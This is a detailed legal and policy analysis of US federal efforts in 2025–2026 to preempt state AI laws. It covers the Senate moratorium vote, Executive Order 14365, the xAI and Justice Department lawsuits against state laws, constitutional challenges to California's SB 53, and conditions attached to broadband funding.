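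The exemptions covered only laws that did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems, a condition that may have canceled them. That same evening, Arnold and Bullock (2025) pointed out in *The AI Moratorium*, a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, that the ELVIS Act applies almost exclusively to AI and that AI companies bear nearly all of its burden. They thought the compromise would most likely fail to protect the laws Blackburn had negotiated for. They also expected years of lawsuits, because any company facing a state law could probably claim in court that the burden was disproportionate.

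R Street, a free-market think tank, predicted the opposite problem in *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward*, warning that states would disguise AI rules as general laws to qualify for the exemption. Both predictions could have come true, since the standard was vague enough for each side to argue its case. But Arnold and Bullock had the better reading of the text, because the comma before the burden test suggests that the test applied to every item on the list. None of the exemptions would have protected a frontier safety law, which regulates only AI developers.

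Blackburn dropped the deal within about a day. A coalition of more than 130 groups had objected that many child safety laws burden AI systems by design, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment*. Blackburn said the provision could let large technology companies "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives". She added Congress could not block the states until it had passed its own laws on children's safety and online privacy. On the night of June 30, she joined Cantwell in proposing to strike the whole section.

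### The 99–1 vote

The Senate adopted Blackburn's amendment to strike the moratorium at 4:24 a.m. on July 1 by 99 votes to 1, according to the Senate Press Gallery's floor log (2025). Cruz himself voted for it. Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina, who opposed the larger package, voted to keep the moratorium.

According to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025), the moratorium's supporters included the White House technology advisers David Sacks and Michael Kratsios, and it was the top priority for companies including Microsoft and Meta. At a hearing in May, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Cruz that it was hard to imagine complying with 50 different sets of rules.

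The opposition was much broader, including 40 state attorneys general, legislators from all 50 states and 17 Republican governors, according to Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington. Arkansas Governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders, Trump's former press secretary, led the governors. In a June 27 letter, the Republican governors (2025) praised the rest of the package and Trump's aim of American dominance in AI. But they objected that the provision would suspend protections their states had already passed while everyone waited for "as-yet-unwritten regulations" from Congress, and that Congress was burying such a large change in a budget bill without public debate.

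The governors cited Arkansas's rules on sexually explicit deepfakes and Utah's disclosure rules, while Blackburn cited children and musicians. They said little about catastrophic risk from frontier models, so the vote is poor evidence that senators wanted states to regulate that risk.

The vote is also poor evidence that 99 senators opposed a moratorium. With all 47 members of the Democratic caucus voting to strike, opponents needed only four Republicans, and two, Blackburn and Susan Collins of Maine, were already sponsoring the amendment. Once the provision was going to lose, its supporters had nothing to gain by voting to keep it. *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* (Brown and O'Brien, 2025) reports Cruz's claim that the compromise would have "passed easily" if Blackburn had stayed with it. Cruz had an interest in saying so, but Jim Steyer of Common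 Sense Media, a children's advocacy group that opposed the moratorium, also thought it might have survived only hours earlier. The Center for American Progress, another opponent, warned its allies that the measure had failed because of how Cruz drafted it to fit the reconciliation rules.

The episode shows that the majority for a moratorium was fragile. One Republican with a home-state industry to protect, Blackburn, could bring it down, and Cruz could not satisfy her without exemptions so wide that they threatened the purpose of the ban. Her stated condition was that federal protections come first, and no version of the moratorium tried to meet it.

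### Whether Congress could order states to stop

Some opponents argued that the House's flat ban was unconstitutional as well as unwise. They relied mainly on *Murphy v. National Collegiate Athletic Association* (2018), in which the Supreme Court struck down a federal law that barred states from authorizing sports betting. Sports leagues had sued New Jersey after it repealed parts of its betting ban in 2014. The Court held that Congress cannot tell state legislatures what they may or may not enact.

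Congress could have achieved the same result by making it a federal offense to run a sports betting business. That law would have applied to private people and overridden any state law purporting to allow such a business. The Court objected to Congress ordering states instead partly because of accountability. When Congress regulates people directly, voters know whom to blame for the rule, and Congress has to pay for enforcing it.

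The moratorium was worded as an order to the states: "no State or political subdivision thereof may enforce" an AI law. The airline statute was also worded as an order to the states, but the Court upheld that kind of clause because of its effect on private companies. Riggs, then a student at Yale Law School, argues in *Moratoria After Murphy* that courts could likewise read an AI moratorium as giving every developer a federal right not to be subject to state AI laws. Riggs suggests that Congress remove the doubt by stating that right in the statute.

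A second objection is that Congress cannot remove state rules without replacing them. Nearly every preemption statute does come with some federal regulation, but Riggs finds no Supreme Court decision requiring this. Riggs also points out that courts already strike down some state laws for burdening interstate commerce when Congress has not legislated at all. Riggs thinks preempting state AI laws without a federal standard would be a bad idea, which makes the legal conclusion more persuasive.

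Riggs's theory works less well for rules that a state makes for itself. The Center for American Progress notes that the moratorium would have stopped a legislature from deciding how its own courts use AI to draft opinions. That restriction is hard to describe as protecting a private company's right to be free of regulation, and a court might have struck down that part of the ban. Laws such as SB 53, which regulate private developers selling across state lines, are much closer to the airline case, so the Constitution would probably not have protected them from the moratorium.

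### The case for a moratorium

A large AI model is much the same product in every state, so a strict rule in one big state can change it for people in all the others, who cannot vote there. Supporters of a pause concluded that the rules should come from Congress, which has the power to regulate interstate commerce. R Street counted more than 1,000 AI-related measures in the states and warned that they would raise costs and make it harder for American companies to compete with China. Supporters also worried about startups, which cannot afford a lawyer for every state. A pause would have given Congress time to write one set of rules before companies had to adapt to many.

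But nothing in the moratorium required Congress to use that time. Companies would have had less reason to accept a federal law once the state laws were blocked. The Center for American Progress argues that disagreement among jurisdictions often makes Congress act, citing the 1990s, when conflicting court decisions about online platforms led to a federal statute on their liability. It also accuses technology companies of opposing federal privacy bills that would have replaced a patchwork of state laws.

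Ten years is also a very long time in AI. A ten-year ban starting in 2015 would have begun before the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was invented. A five-year ban would have been easier to defend, especially with a provision ending it early if Congress missed a deadline for its own rules.

Most of the 1,000 measures were bills, and most bills never become law. The worry about startups is reasonable for laws on hiring or lending software, which can apply to small companies. It is a weak objection to the frontier laws that followed, which put most of their duties on large developers. R Street's article doesn't estimate how much state laws slow American companies down, so its argument about China is hard to assess.

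### The defense bill

Supporters tried again in September 2025. Cruz published a legislative framework for AI, and Representative Michael Baumgartner, a Republican from Washington state, introduced the *American Artificial Intelligence Leadership and Uniformity Act* (2025), which included a temporary moratorium and required a federal action plan. Neither advanced quickly. On November 17, news outlets reported that House Republican leaders were considering using the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense policy bill, to preempt state AI laws. Trump publicly backed preemption the next day.

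Congress has passed a defense authorization bill every year for more than six decades, so members often attach measures that would struggle to pass alone. The Byrd rule does not apply to the defense bill, so Republicans could have gone back to a flat ban without any broadband money. But they would have needed 60 votes in the Senate, including at least seven from outside their party, and in July they had not been able to hold 50.

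The same coalition formed again, with Senator Josh Hawley, Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene and Governor Sanders, all Republicans, speaking out against the plan. In a November 26 letter to the leaders of both parties, House members opposed any moratorium in the defense bill (Office of Rep. Matsui, 2025). In early December Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, conceded that the defense bill was not the right place for a moratorium, and the final act left state AI laws alone. By then a draft executive order against those laws had been circulating for two weeks, and Trump signed the final version on December 11.

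## The December 2025 executive order and lawsuits against state laws

Executive Order 14365 makes it US policy to sustain "global AI dominance through a minimally burdensome national policy framework for AI." In the order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Trump argues that 50 different state regulatory regimes make compliance harder, particularly for start-ups. He also argues that states increasingly require companies to build ideological bias into their models, and that some states regulate conduct beyond their borders.

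The only state law the order singles out is Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination, which it cites as an example of ideological bias. The order doesn't mention catastrophic risk or any frontier safety law, although Newsom had signed one, California's SB 53, ten weeks earlier.

Trump also concedes that the national standard he wants does not exist yet. Until it does, the order tells the administration to "check the most onerous and excessive laws" from the states. The concession is awkward for any federal lawyer who argues in court that federal law already preempts SB 53, because that lawyer will have to identify the law and reconcile the argument with the president's statement.

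The order sets up a team of government lawyers to sue states (section 3) and requires a published list of objectionable state laws (section 4). It also calls for conditions on federal grants, proceedings at two regulatory agencies, and a legislative proposal to Congress. All of these are instructions to federal officials. Under its final section, the order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government, and a developer that California fined under SB 53 could not use the order as a defense.

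### The Task Force and the missing list

Section 3 gave the attorney general 30 days to create an AI Litigation Task Force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws that are inconsistent with the order's policy. The section suggests two grounds for a challenge, that a law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce or that existing federal regulations preempt it, but it also covers any law that is "otherwise unlawful" in the attorney general's judgment. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) reads this as permission to use any other legal basis the Justice Department can find.

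The Task Force uses the president's policy to help choose which state laws to challenge, but for each one it still has to identify a constitutional provision or federal law that the state has violated, because conflict with a president's policy does not by itself make a state law unlawful.

Section 4 required the Commerce Department to publish an evaluation of state AI laws by March 11, 2026, identifying the "onerous" ones and those it was referring to the Task Force. At a minimum, the department had to flag laws that make AI models alter truthful outputs and laws that may compel developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. The administration sees Colorado's law as belonging to the first category. The second could cover the frontier laws, which mostly require disclosure, and Baker Botts named both SB 53 and the RAISE Act as laws the department might flag.

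The Commerce Department missed its deadline to publish the list. Andy Jung of TechFreedom, a technology policy think tank, wrote in a Washington Legal Foundation commentary (WLF, 2026) that the list was still unpublished on June 22, and it does not appear to have come out since. Only the Justice Department, which set up the Task Force on January 9, met its deadline.

The Task Force can sue without the Commerce Department's list, since the order says only that the Task Force's targets may include laws on it. The delay has mattered more for the grant conditions and one of the agency proceedings, which depend on the list. It has also left California, New York and Illinois without an official statement on whether the administration considers their frontier AI laws unlawful.

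### The Colorado case

Colorado's AI Act, which Governor Jared Polis signed in May 2024, covered "high-risk" AI systems, those that make or substantially influence decisions about people's jobs, housing, loans, education and similar matters. It required developers and users of these systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, intentional or not, and to make various disclosures. The legislature had already postponed the act once, to June 30, 2026.

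On April 9, 2026, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, in federal court. xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) makes four constitutional claims:

- The act compels speech, because xAI would have to change what its chatbot Grok says to fit the state's views on race and diversity.
- It regulates commerce outside Colorado, because it applies wherever an AI system affects a Colorado resident, and xAI has no offices in the state.
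- Its key terms, such as "high-risk", are too vague.
- It violates the Equal Protection Clause, which forbids states to deny people the equal protection of the laws.

The Justice Department asked to join the case on April 24, arguing only the equal protection claim. According to Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law*, this appears to be the first federal attempt to invalidate a state AI law since the executive order.

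*DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, 2026) describes the Justice Department's two arguments against the act. The first is that the act compels discrimination. Suppose a hiring tool never sees an applicant's race but recommends 30% of white applicants and 20% of Black applicants. A developer worried about liability for the gap might adjust the scores by race to close it, which the department says would be discrimination required by the state. The second argument is that the act permits discrimination, because it exempts systems used only to widen a pool of applicants "to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination".

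Neither argument was certain to succeed. Federal employment law has imposed liability for unintentional disparities since the 1970s, so the first argument, taken to its conclusion, would also threaten federal civil rights law. The act covered only "unlawful" differential treatment or impact, so Colorado could argue that it added little to what was already illegal. The second argument was narrower and perhaps stronger, but a court that accepted it could have struck out only the exemption and left the rest of the act in force.

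The Justice Department (2026) announced the intervention in political terms, with one official saying that laws requiring companies to "infect their products with woke DEI ideology are illegal." Its press release does not mention the Task Force, and Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) reported that the department did not immediately answer when asked whether the suit was part of the Task Force's work. The complaint cites the order's policy, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s Algorithmic Discrimination Law*. The case is clearly the kind the order was meant to produce, whether or not the Task Force ran it.

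Colorado offered little resistance. Weiser agreed not to enforce the act against xAI until the court had ruled on a request for a preliminary injunction, an order that suspends a law while a case proceeds. xAI would not file that request until Weiser had finished writing rules to implement the act. According to WLF, the court blocked all enforcement on April 27, which Jung counts as the Task Force's first win. That seems generous, because the parties had just agreed to postpone the injunction dispute, and the order most likely put their agreement into effect without deciding who was right.

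The legislature then passed a bill replacing the act with a narrower one, and Polis signed it on May 14, about six weeks before the original would have taken effect. No judge had ruled on any of the constitutional claims. In July, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reported that a new federal proposal still singled out the Colorado law, even though the state had already repealed it.

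### xAI's suits in California and Minnesota

xAI has done worse against states that defended their laws. In December 2025 it sued to block AB 2013, a California law that requires developers of generative AI to publish information about the data they used for training. The district court refused a preliminary injunction, and xAI's appeal was pending before the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, in late April 2026, according to Cooper and colleagues.

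This case, *xAI v. Bonta*, is the nearest thing to a test of SB 53, because AB 2013 and SB 53 both make AI developers publish information about their models. The two laws aren't a close match, though, since a list of training data raises trade secret questions that a safety framework mostly does not. The court's refusal to suspend AB 2013 before a full hearing means that xAI did not make a strong enough case for suspension, not that the law is constitutional.

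The third suit challenged a Minnesota law against "nudification", the use of AI to make nude images of real people. Companies that let users do this face fines of up to $500,000 per violation. xAI sued on July 29, 2026, three days before the law took effect, arguing that the law violated the First Amendment.

This time the Justice Department filed a statement of interest, which lets the government give its opinion without becoming a party to the case. Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026) reports that the department invoked the December order and objected that Minnesota's definition of intimate body parts was broader than the federal one, so that the state law would cover an AI-generated image of a shirtless man in a swimming pool. Gizmodo's *DOJ Throws Support Behind xAI’s Fight Against Minnesota AI Nudification Ban* adds that the department cited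 the federal Take It Down Act, which requires platforms to remove reported intimate images within 48 hours, but did not explicitly ask the judge for an injunction.

The department's comparison shows that Minnesota's law is stricter than federal law, but not that the two conflict. A company can comply with both by removing reported images within 48 hours and stopping its software from making such images. Minnesota can impose the stricter requirement unless Congress meant the federal rule to be the maximum.

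Judge Donovan Frank denied xAI's request for an injunction on September 4. MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection* (2026) reports that he called the constitutional issues "complex" and left them for later in the case, but noted that the state had acted "democratically and nearly unanimously" against an undisputed harm. He also said xAI had waited too long to sue. Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'* quotes him as finding "without hesitation" that the balance of interests favored the state. The ruling may not predict how a court would treat a dispute over safety paperwork, because it is unusually hard to argue for deregulating fake nude images.

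### The dormant Commerce Clause

The order's complaint about states regulating beyond their borders refers to a doctrine called the dormant Commerce Clause. The Constitution gives Congress power over interstate commerce, and courts infer from this that states may not unduly obstruct that commerce even when Congress has passed no law. Courts are most likely to strike down a state law that favors local businesses over out-of-state ones. They can also strike down a law that treats both alike if its burden on interstate commerce clearly exceeds its local benefits, under a balancing test from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970).

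The Supreme Court made such challenges harder in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from pigs whose mothers were kept in very small pens. The state imports nearly all its pork, so most of the cost fell on farmers elsewhere. The producers argued that a state law is almost always invalid if its practical effect is to control business in other states, and all nine justices rejected that rule.

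The producers also lost under the *Pike* test, by 5 votes to 4, but the majority did not agree on why. Three justices in the majority thought judges have no way to weigh economic costs against moral benefits such as the humane treatment of animals. The four justices in the minority would have let the producers try to prove their case. The balancing test therefore survives, and a challenger to a state AI law could still use it.

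Perault and Ramaswamy (2025), in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, argue that proposals in California and New York risk failing the Commerce Clause balancing test. They work at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with large investments in AI. They say the bills' complex administrative processes impose costs far beyond the states' borders, and that these costs far outweigh the local benefits. Their article appeared in September 2025, before Newsom signed SB 53 and New York rewrote the RAISE Act.

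A post on Notice & Comment, the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog, explains why AI might be different from pork. A farmer can build separate pens for the pigs that supply California, but training a second frontier model to satisfy one state would be "a billion dollar undertaking", and no laboratory could afford 50 training runs that each take months. One state's training requirements therefore change the model that people in every other state get.

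This is a good argument against a law that dictates how to train a model. It is much weaker against SB 53, which lets a company train any model as long as it publishes a framework, follows it and reports incidents. A developer can write one framework for the whole country. Following it may well affect how the company trains its models, but the company wrote the commitments itself. The argument would have applied better to the original RAISE Act, which banned deploying models that create an "unreasonable" risk, although even that ban covered only deployment in New York.

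Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act favors local companies. SB 53 covers developers wherever they are based, and several of the largest, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, are headquartered in California, so the state's own industry bears much of the cost. LawAI thinks a federal court is unlikely to override the New York legislature's judgment on the RAISE Act. It says a law that burdened out-of-state developers while exempting local ones, by contrast, would probably be unconstitutional.

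Under the *Pike* test, a court would compare the cost of documents, reports and compliance staff with the benefit of preventing mass casualties. The states can't prove how many deaths their laws will prevent, so a skeptical judge might call the benefit speculative. But the burden is small for companies with more than $500 million in revenue, and a challenger would have to show it is *clearly* excessive. The dormant Commerce Clause is a weak basis for challenging the frontier laws as they now stand.

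### Compelled speech

The First Amendment limits a state's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. Courts give states more room to compel commercial speech. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), a state may require a business to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about its own services, if the requirement is reasonably related to a legitimate state interest and not unduly burdensome. Requirements outside that category usually have to meet a much stricter test.

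A challenger to SB 53 would try to show that the law makes companies disclose disputed judgments as well as facts. Whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon is partly a matter of fact, but experts disagree in their judgments about where to set the threshold for concern and whether the safeguards are adequate. A company that thinks catastrophic risk is mostly hype must still publish a document explaining how it assesses that risk.

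Two Ninth Circuit decisions from 2024 support this argument. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, the court held that California probably could not make social media companies report how they define and moderate categories such as hate speech and disinformation, because the reports would force them to take positions on controversial subjects. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, it held that the state probably could not require online businesses to write assessments of the risk that their services would expose children to harmful content. California described those laws, like SB 53, as transparency or safety measures, and the summaries of catastrophic risk assessments that SB 53 requires look somewhat similar to the reports and assessments in those cases.

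California has good answers. Both earlier laws concerned speech itself, such as what people post and what children read, and the court worried that the state was using disclosure to push companies into censoring it. SB 53 concerns weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and its reports are closer to the safety information that governments have long required from chemical plants and drug companies. The law also doesn't prescribe what a framework must conclude, and it lets developers redact trade secrets and information whose release would endanger cybersecurity or public safety.

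The duties to publish a framework and summaries of risk assessments are central to California's law, and they are also the most vulnerable to a compelled-speech challenge. A court would probably uphold the requirement to report incidents to the Office of Emergency Services, because the reports are short, confidential statements of fact. The whistleblower provisions restrict retaliation and compel little speech. A court could strike down only the publication duties, which would leave California with incident reporting and whistleblower protections but without the public commitments.

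Compelled speech is the strongest available theory for challenging the frontier laws. These laws mainly require disclosure, and the Ninth Circuit, which would hear an appeal over SB 53, has ruled against other California disclosure laws on this ground. Those rulings don't bind the federal courts that would hear cases from New York or Illinois. California would probably still win on most of SB 53, but the outcome is harder to predict than under the Commerce Clause.

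California and New York made their laws less vulnerable to a Commerce Clause challenge when they dropped the stricter provisions of SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act, but this also left the laws relying on the kind of duty that compelled speech claims are used to challenge.

### Conflict with existing federal law

The order's other suggested ground, that existing federal regulations preempt a state law, is the weakest against SB 53. No federal rule requires frontier developers to keep their safety plans secret or exempts them from reporting incidents. The White House's voluntary accord with AI companies does not preempt state law.

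Federal lawyers could look for a conflict in older statutes. The order points to the Federal Trade Commission Act's ban on deceptive practices, on the theory that a state law requiring a model to give untruthful answers makes its developer deceive customers. That theory might work against Colorado's law, but SB 53 and the RAISE Act do not regulate a model's answers. A conflict over classified information or a federal contract is easier to imagine, but SB 53's redaction rules and its exception for federal contracts already address those cases.

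*The Coming AI Preemption War*, an analysis by the law firm Manatt, describes the administration's theories as "powerful in the abstract but fragile or untested in application". That is about right for the speech claims but too favorable a description of the conflict argument, which will stay weak until Congress passes a law that state laws could conflict with.

### Who would sue, and when

The Justice Department does not appear to have sued over any of the three frontier laws by early December 2026. In November it created another AI task force, but its job is to coordinate the department's criminal and civil enforcement involving AI (Dille, 2026, *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*), not to challenge states.

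One reason for the lack of suits may be that the strongest claim, under the First Amendment, belongs to the developers whom a state compels to speak rather than to the government. In Colorado, the department could join a suit that xAI had already started. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 lets the attorney general intervene in private equal protection cases about race, sex and similar characteristics, which may explain why the department argued equal protection and left the other three claims to xAI. The equal protection argument would not work against SB 53, which does not classify anyone by race or sex or hold developers liable for disparities between groups.

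The federal government can sue a state directly on the claim that federal law preempts a state law, as it did over Arizona's immigration statute in 2010. For frontier AI, that would mean leading with preemption, its weakest theory. Jung writes in the WLF commentary that the Justice Department faces greater challenges in cases it brings on its own and that lawsuits can deal with only one law at a time.

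A private plaintiff may be hard to find. OpenAI asked California in August to strengthen SB 53, and a company that sued to avoid publishing its safety plans would make people wonder what was in them. The most likely plaintiff is xAI, which brought all three suits described here.

Timing would count against a company that asked for an emergency order now. Frank faulted xAI for suing only days before Minnesota's law took effect. SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, so a company challenging it would have to explain why it had waited eleven months. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on January 1, 2027, and a suit filed in late December would face the same objection as xAI's. A company that sues late can still win its case, but it has to comply with the law until then.

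### Whether the threat of a lawsuit is enough

States can change a law to avoid a lawsuit, and Colorado is the best evidence that the administration's threats work. When xAI sued on April 9, the legislative session was due to end in the second week of May, and according to xAI's complaint, nobody had introduced a bill that session to amend the act. Five weeks later the act was gone. In 2025 the legislature had failed to fix it and only postponed it, so the lawsuit and the federal intervention probably made a difference.

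But Colorado's leaders had wanted to change the law for two years, which is why xAI quotes them at length. Polis expressed "reservations" when he signed the act, and within weeks he, Weiser and the bill's own sponsor promised to revise it. In August 2025 Weiser called it "really problematic". An attorney general who thinks a law needs fixing has little reason to spend years defending it. The June 30 deadline would also have forced a decision in 2026 even without a lawsuit.

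Elsewhere the order has not stopped states from legislating. Six months after the order, an Associated Press story in the Winnipeg Free Press reported that states were increasingly regulating chatbots, employers' use of AI and the prevention of AI catastrophes. Lawmakers had retreated from broader bills, including ones on bias, but they did so because governors had vetoed or derailed such bills as too hard on the industry. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group for technology companies, reached a similar conclusion about the year as a whole. *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year* (Jones, 2026) describes bipartisan interest in regulating AI.

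The frontier laws have, if anything, become stricter. Illinois added mandatory audits in July, seven months after Trump signed the order, and CSIS also lists frontier bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. New York is the only possible exception. Hochul agreed to weaken the RAISE Act the same month Trump signed the order, and she gave up the provision most open to a Commerce Clause challenge. The threat of a federal suit may have influenced her, but a wish to match California's law explains the change just as well.

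The threat of a lawsuit could also keep legislators from introducing bills or lead their lawyers to weaken them in drafting, and nobody can count those cases. A state with a small legal budget has more to fear from years of litigation than California does. But for the three states that already have frontier AI laws, the threat has become less convincing with each month that the Task Force has not sued.

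## Withholding federal money and using agencies to displace state laws

Besides lawsuits, the December 2025 executive order relies on conditions attached to federal money, a reporting standard from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) and a policy statement from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). By early December 2026 none of these had displaced a state law.

### Broadband money

The largest known sum is in BEAD, the $42.45 billion broadband program that Cruz tried to use against state AI laws in 2025. States spend their shares first on building networks. They can spend the remainder, called non-deployment money, on related purposes such as teaching people to get online. In 2025 the Trump administration changed the program's rules to cut construction costs, and the remainder grew to more than $20 billion, according to *New BEAD*, a post on the consultant's blog POTs and PANs.

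The order, as published in the Federal Register, gave the Commerce Department until March 11, 2026, to issue a notice denying this money to states with "onerous" AI laws "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law". Cruz's version failed partly because it threatened half-built rural networks. The order avoids that threat by letting states keep their construction money.

In 2023 the Commerce Department allocated about $1.86 billion of BEAD money to California, $1.04 billion to Illinois and $665 million to New York. Broadband Breakfast's *Missouri Lawmakers Fear AI BIll Could Jeopardize Non-Deployment Funds* (2026) cites an estimate that $22 billion of the national total, a little over half, will not go to construction. If the same share applied in each state, California could lose just under $1 billion, Illinois about $540 million and New York about $345 million. These figures are rough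 because the actual share varies by state.

The department missed its deadline for the notice. On March 6 Arielle Roth, who runs the Commerce agency in charge of BEAD, said it needed more time to review comments, according to Community Networks' *BEAD ‘Non-Deployment’ Fund Guidance A No Show, Creating More Delays*. She later promised guidance for the summer. Stateside's *Broadband Funding Advances, Digital Equity Returns* reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told senators in February that states would get the money. Stateside also reports that it was unclear how the department would enforce the AI condition. The condition does not yet disqualify any state because it depends on a list of onerous laws that the department has not published.

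Even so, the threat has had some effect. In April, some Missouri lawmakers were reluctant to advance an AI bill because they feared it would cost the state $900 million, Broadband Breakfast reported.

### The limits on spending conditions

Congress can offer states money in return for policies it could not order them to adopt. In 1984 it told the transportation secretary to withhold 5% of highway funds from states that let people under 21 buy alcohol. South Dakota, which allowed 19-year-olds to buy weak beer, sued and lost.

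In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Supreme Court said that federal spending must serve the general welfare. Any condition on the money must be clear enough for states to know what they are accepting, must relate to the purpose of the federal program, and must not require anything the Constitution forbids. The Court added that financial pressure could in principle become compulsion, but South Dakota stood to lose less than half of 1% of its budget.

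In *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012), the Court found that Congress was compelling states by threatening their funding. The Affordable Care Act called for states to extend Medicaid, the health program for people with low incomes, to more adults, and a state that refused could lose all its federal Medicaid funding. That funding made up more than 10% of the average state's budget, and Chief Justice John Roberts called the threat "a gun to the head."

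California would have trouble showing that the BEAD condition is coercive. Its budget is more than $300 billion a year, so a one-time loss of $1 billion would be about 0.3% of one year's spending. Missouri's $900 million is closer to 2% of its budget, which is still far below the level in *NFIB*.

The states have a better argument that the condition is unrelated to broadband. In *Dole*, the drinking age affected highway safety because teenagers were driving across state lines to drink. Broadband Breakfast's *Uncertain Reactions to the Executive Order on AI and BEAD Non-Deployment Funds* reports that the order seems written with this test in mind, since it tells the Commerce Department to explain how a "fragmented State regulatory landscape for AI" threatens BEAD networks. It's hard to see how SB 53 would threaten them, since it makes a handful of AI companies publish safety plans, which does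 not slow anyone laying cable in rural California. But courts have rarely struck down a spending condition for being unrelated, so California could not count on this argument.

The timing of the AI condition is also a problem for the government. States drew up their broadband plans before anyone attached the condition to the program, and the Court said in *NFIB* that Congress may not surprise states with new conditions after they have accepted a program's terms.

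The most serious defect is that Congress did not write the condition. *Dole* and *NFIB* concerned conditions in statutes. The Constitution gives the spending power to Congress, so the executive can add a condition only if a statute lets it. In 2017 Trump ordered officials to withhold grants from cities that limited their cooperation with immigration enforcement. The Ninth Circuit held in *San Francisco v. Trump* (2018) that he could not do this without authority from Congress. The court was not persuaded by the government's argument that the order, much like the BEAD provision, applied only as far as the law allowed.

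This time the administration claims authority from Congress. According to Lawfare, the order relies on the parts of the BEAD statute that cover the approval of state plans and the use of funds, neither of which mentions AI. House Energy and Commerce Democrats (2026) wrote to Roth in March that Congress had deliberately let states choose among a broad range of uses. They oppose the order politically, but the history supports them. In 2025 the Senate considered tying BEAD money to state AI laws and voted 99–1 to remove the proposal. A failed bill is weak evidence of what an older statute means, but the vote makes it harder to argue that the department already had this power.

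### Conditions on other grants

The order also directs every federal agency to review its discretionary grants, whose recipients officials choose, and decide whether it may deny them to states with AI laws that conflict with the order's policy. A state that already has such a law could still qualify by signing a binding agreement not to enforce it while the grant lasts. This instruction has no deadline and covers laws not on the Commerce Department's list. Broadband Breakfast reviewed the main federal attempts to override state AI laws in late November and did not mention any grant with such a condition.

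Suppose an agency offered California a three-year grant for disaster planning on the condition that the state promise not to enforce SB 53 during those three years. The governor probably could not make that promise alone, because the attorney general, who is elected separately, enforces SB 53.

The agency would again need authority from Congress, but each grant program has its own statute, and some give officials wide discretion over terms. Several appeals courts rejected the immigration conditions that the first Trump administration put on police grants, but the Second Circuit, which covers New York, upheld them in 2020 because it read the grant statute as giving officials more discretion. The administration would therefore have a better chance in court with a carefully chosen grant program than with BEAD, although the sums are likely to be smaller and the condition would still have to relate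 to the program's purpose.

### A reporting standard from the FCC

The FCC regulates telephone, broadcast, cable and satellite communications. In September 2025 its chair, Brendan Carr, said the agency was exploring whether it could preempt "heavy handed" state AI laws, but experts doubted it could, according to Route Fifty's *FCC chair floats preempting state AI laws* (2025). The FCC raised the question that month in an inquiry into obstacles to building wired networks. Section 253 of the Communications Act lets the agency override state rules that prevent companies from offering telecommunications services.

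A group of 23 attorneys general replied in December that their AI laws had nothing to do with telecommunications networks. Their examples included laws on rent-setting software and consumer scams, according to Duane Morris' *23 State Attorneys General Urge FCC to Stand Down*. They argued that if section 253 covered decisions made by software, the FCC could regulate everything "from self-driving cars to the practice of law" (quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *State Attorneys General to FCC*).

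The December order goes further than the inquiry. It requires the FCC chair to open a proceeding to consider a national standard for what AI developers report and disclose, which would override any conflicting state law. Carr announced the next day that the FCC would do so, according to *FCC to Start Mulling Federal AI Standards, Carr Says* (Roy, 2025). The chair's 90 days begin only when the Commerce Department publishes its list, so the FCC has missed no deadline. The proceeding does not appear to have begun, though the order does not prevent Carr from starting early.

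This provision comes closer than any other in the order to what the frontier laws require. A valid FCC standard could replace the states' different deadlines for reporting a critical safety incident with a single national one.

The obstacle is a case the FCC lost. Telephone companies recover the cost of their equipment from customers over several years, and in the early 1980s the FCC adopted accounting rules that let them recover it faster. It then told state regulators to use the same rules when setting local call prices, which would have raised those prices in the short run. The FCC argued that slower state schedules would frustrate its policy of encouraging competition and new technology.

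The Supreme Court ruled for the states in *Louisiana Public Service Commission v. FCC* (1986), because the Communications Act left local rates to them. The Court wrote that "an agency literally has no power to act" unless Congress gives it that power. Under the Supremacy Clause, a federal regulation outranks state law only because it carries out a statute, so a regulation that goes beyond the statute can't override state law. An agency can't expand its own authority by deciding that state laws interfere with its policy.

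The FCC's position on AI is weaker than its position on telephone rates was. The Communications Act covers telephone companies, but a developer that trains a model or writes a safety plan is not providing a communications service. The FCC lost a similar fight over net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic alike. In 2018, it gave up most of its authority over broadband while trying to forbid states from adopting net neutrality rules. A federal appeals court threw out that ban in *Mozilla v. FCC* (2019), reasoning that the agency could not preempt state law in an area where it had no power to regulate. California's net neutrality law later survived a challenge in the Ninth Circuit.

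An FCC standard could affect California even if it preempted no state law, because SB 53's clause on federal incident reporting standards lets the state accept a voluntary standard.

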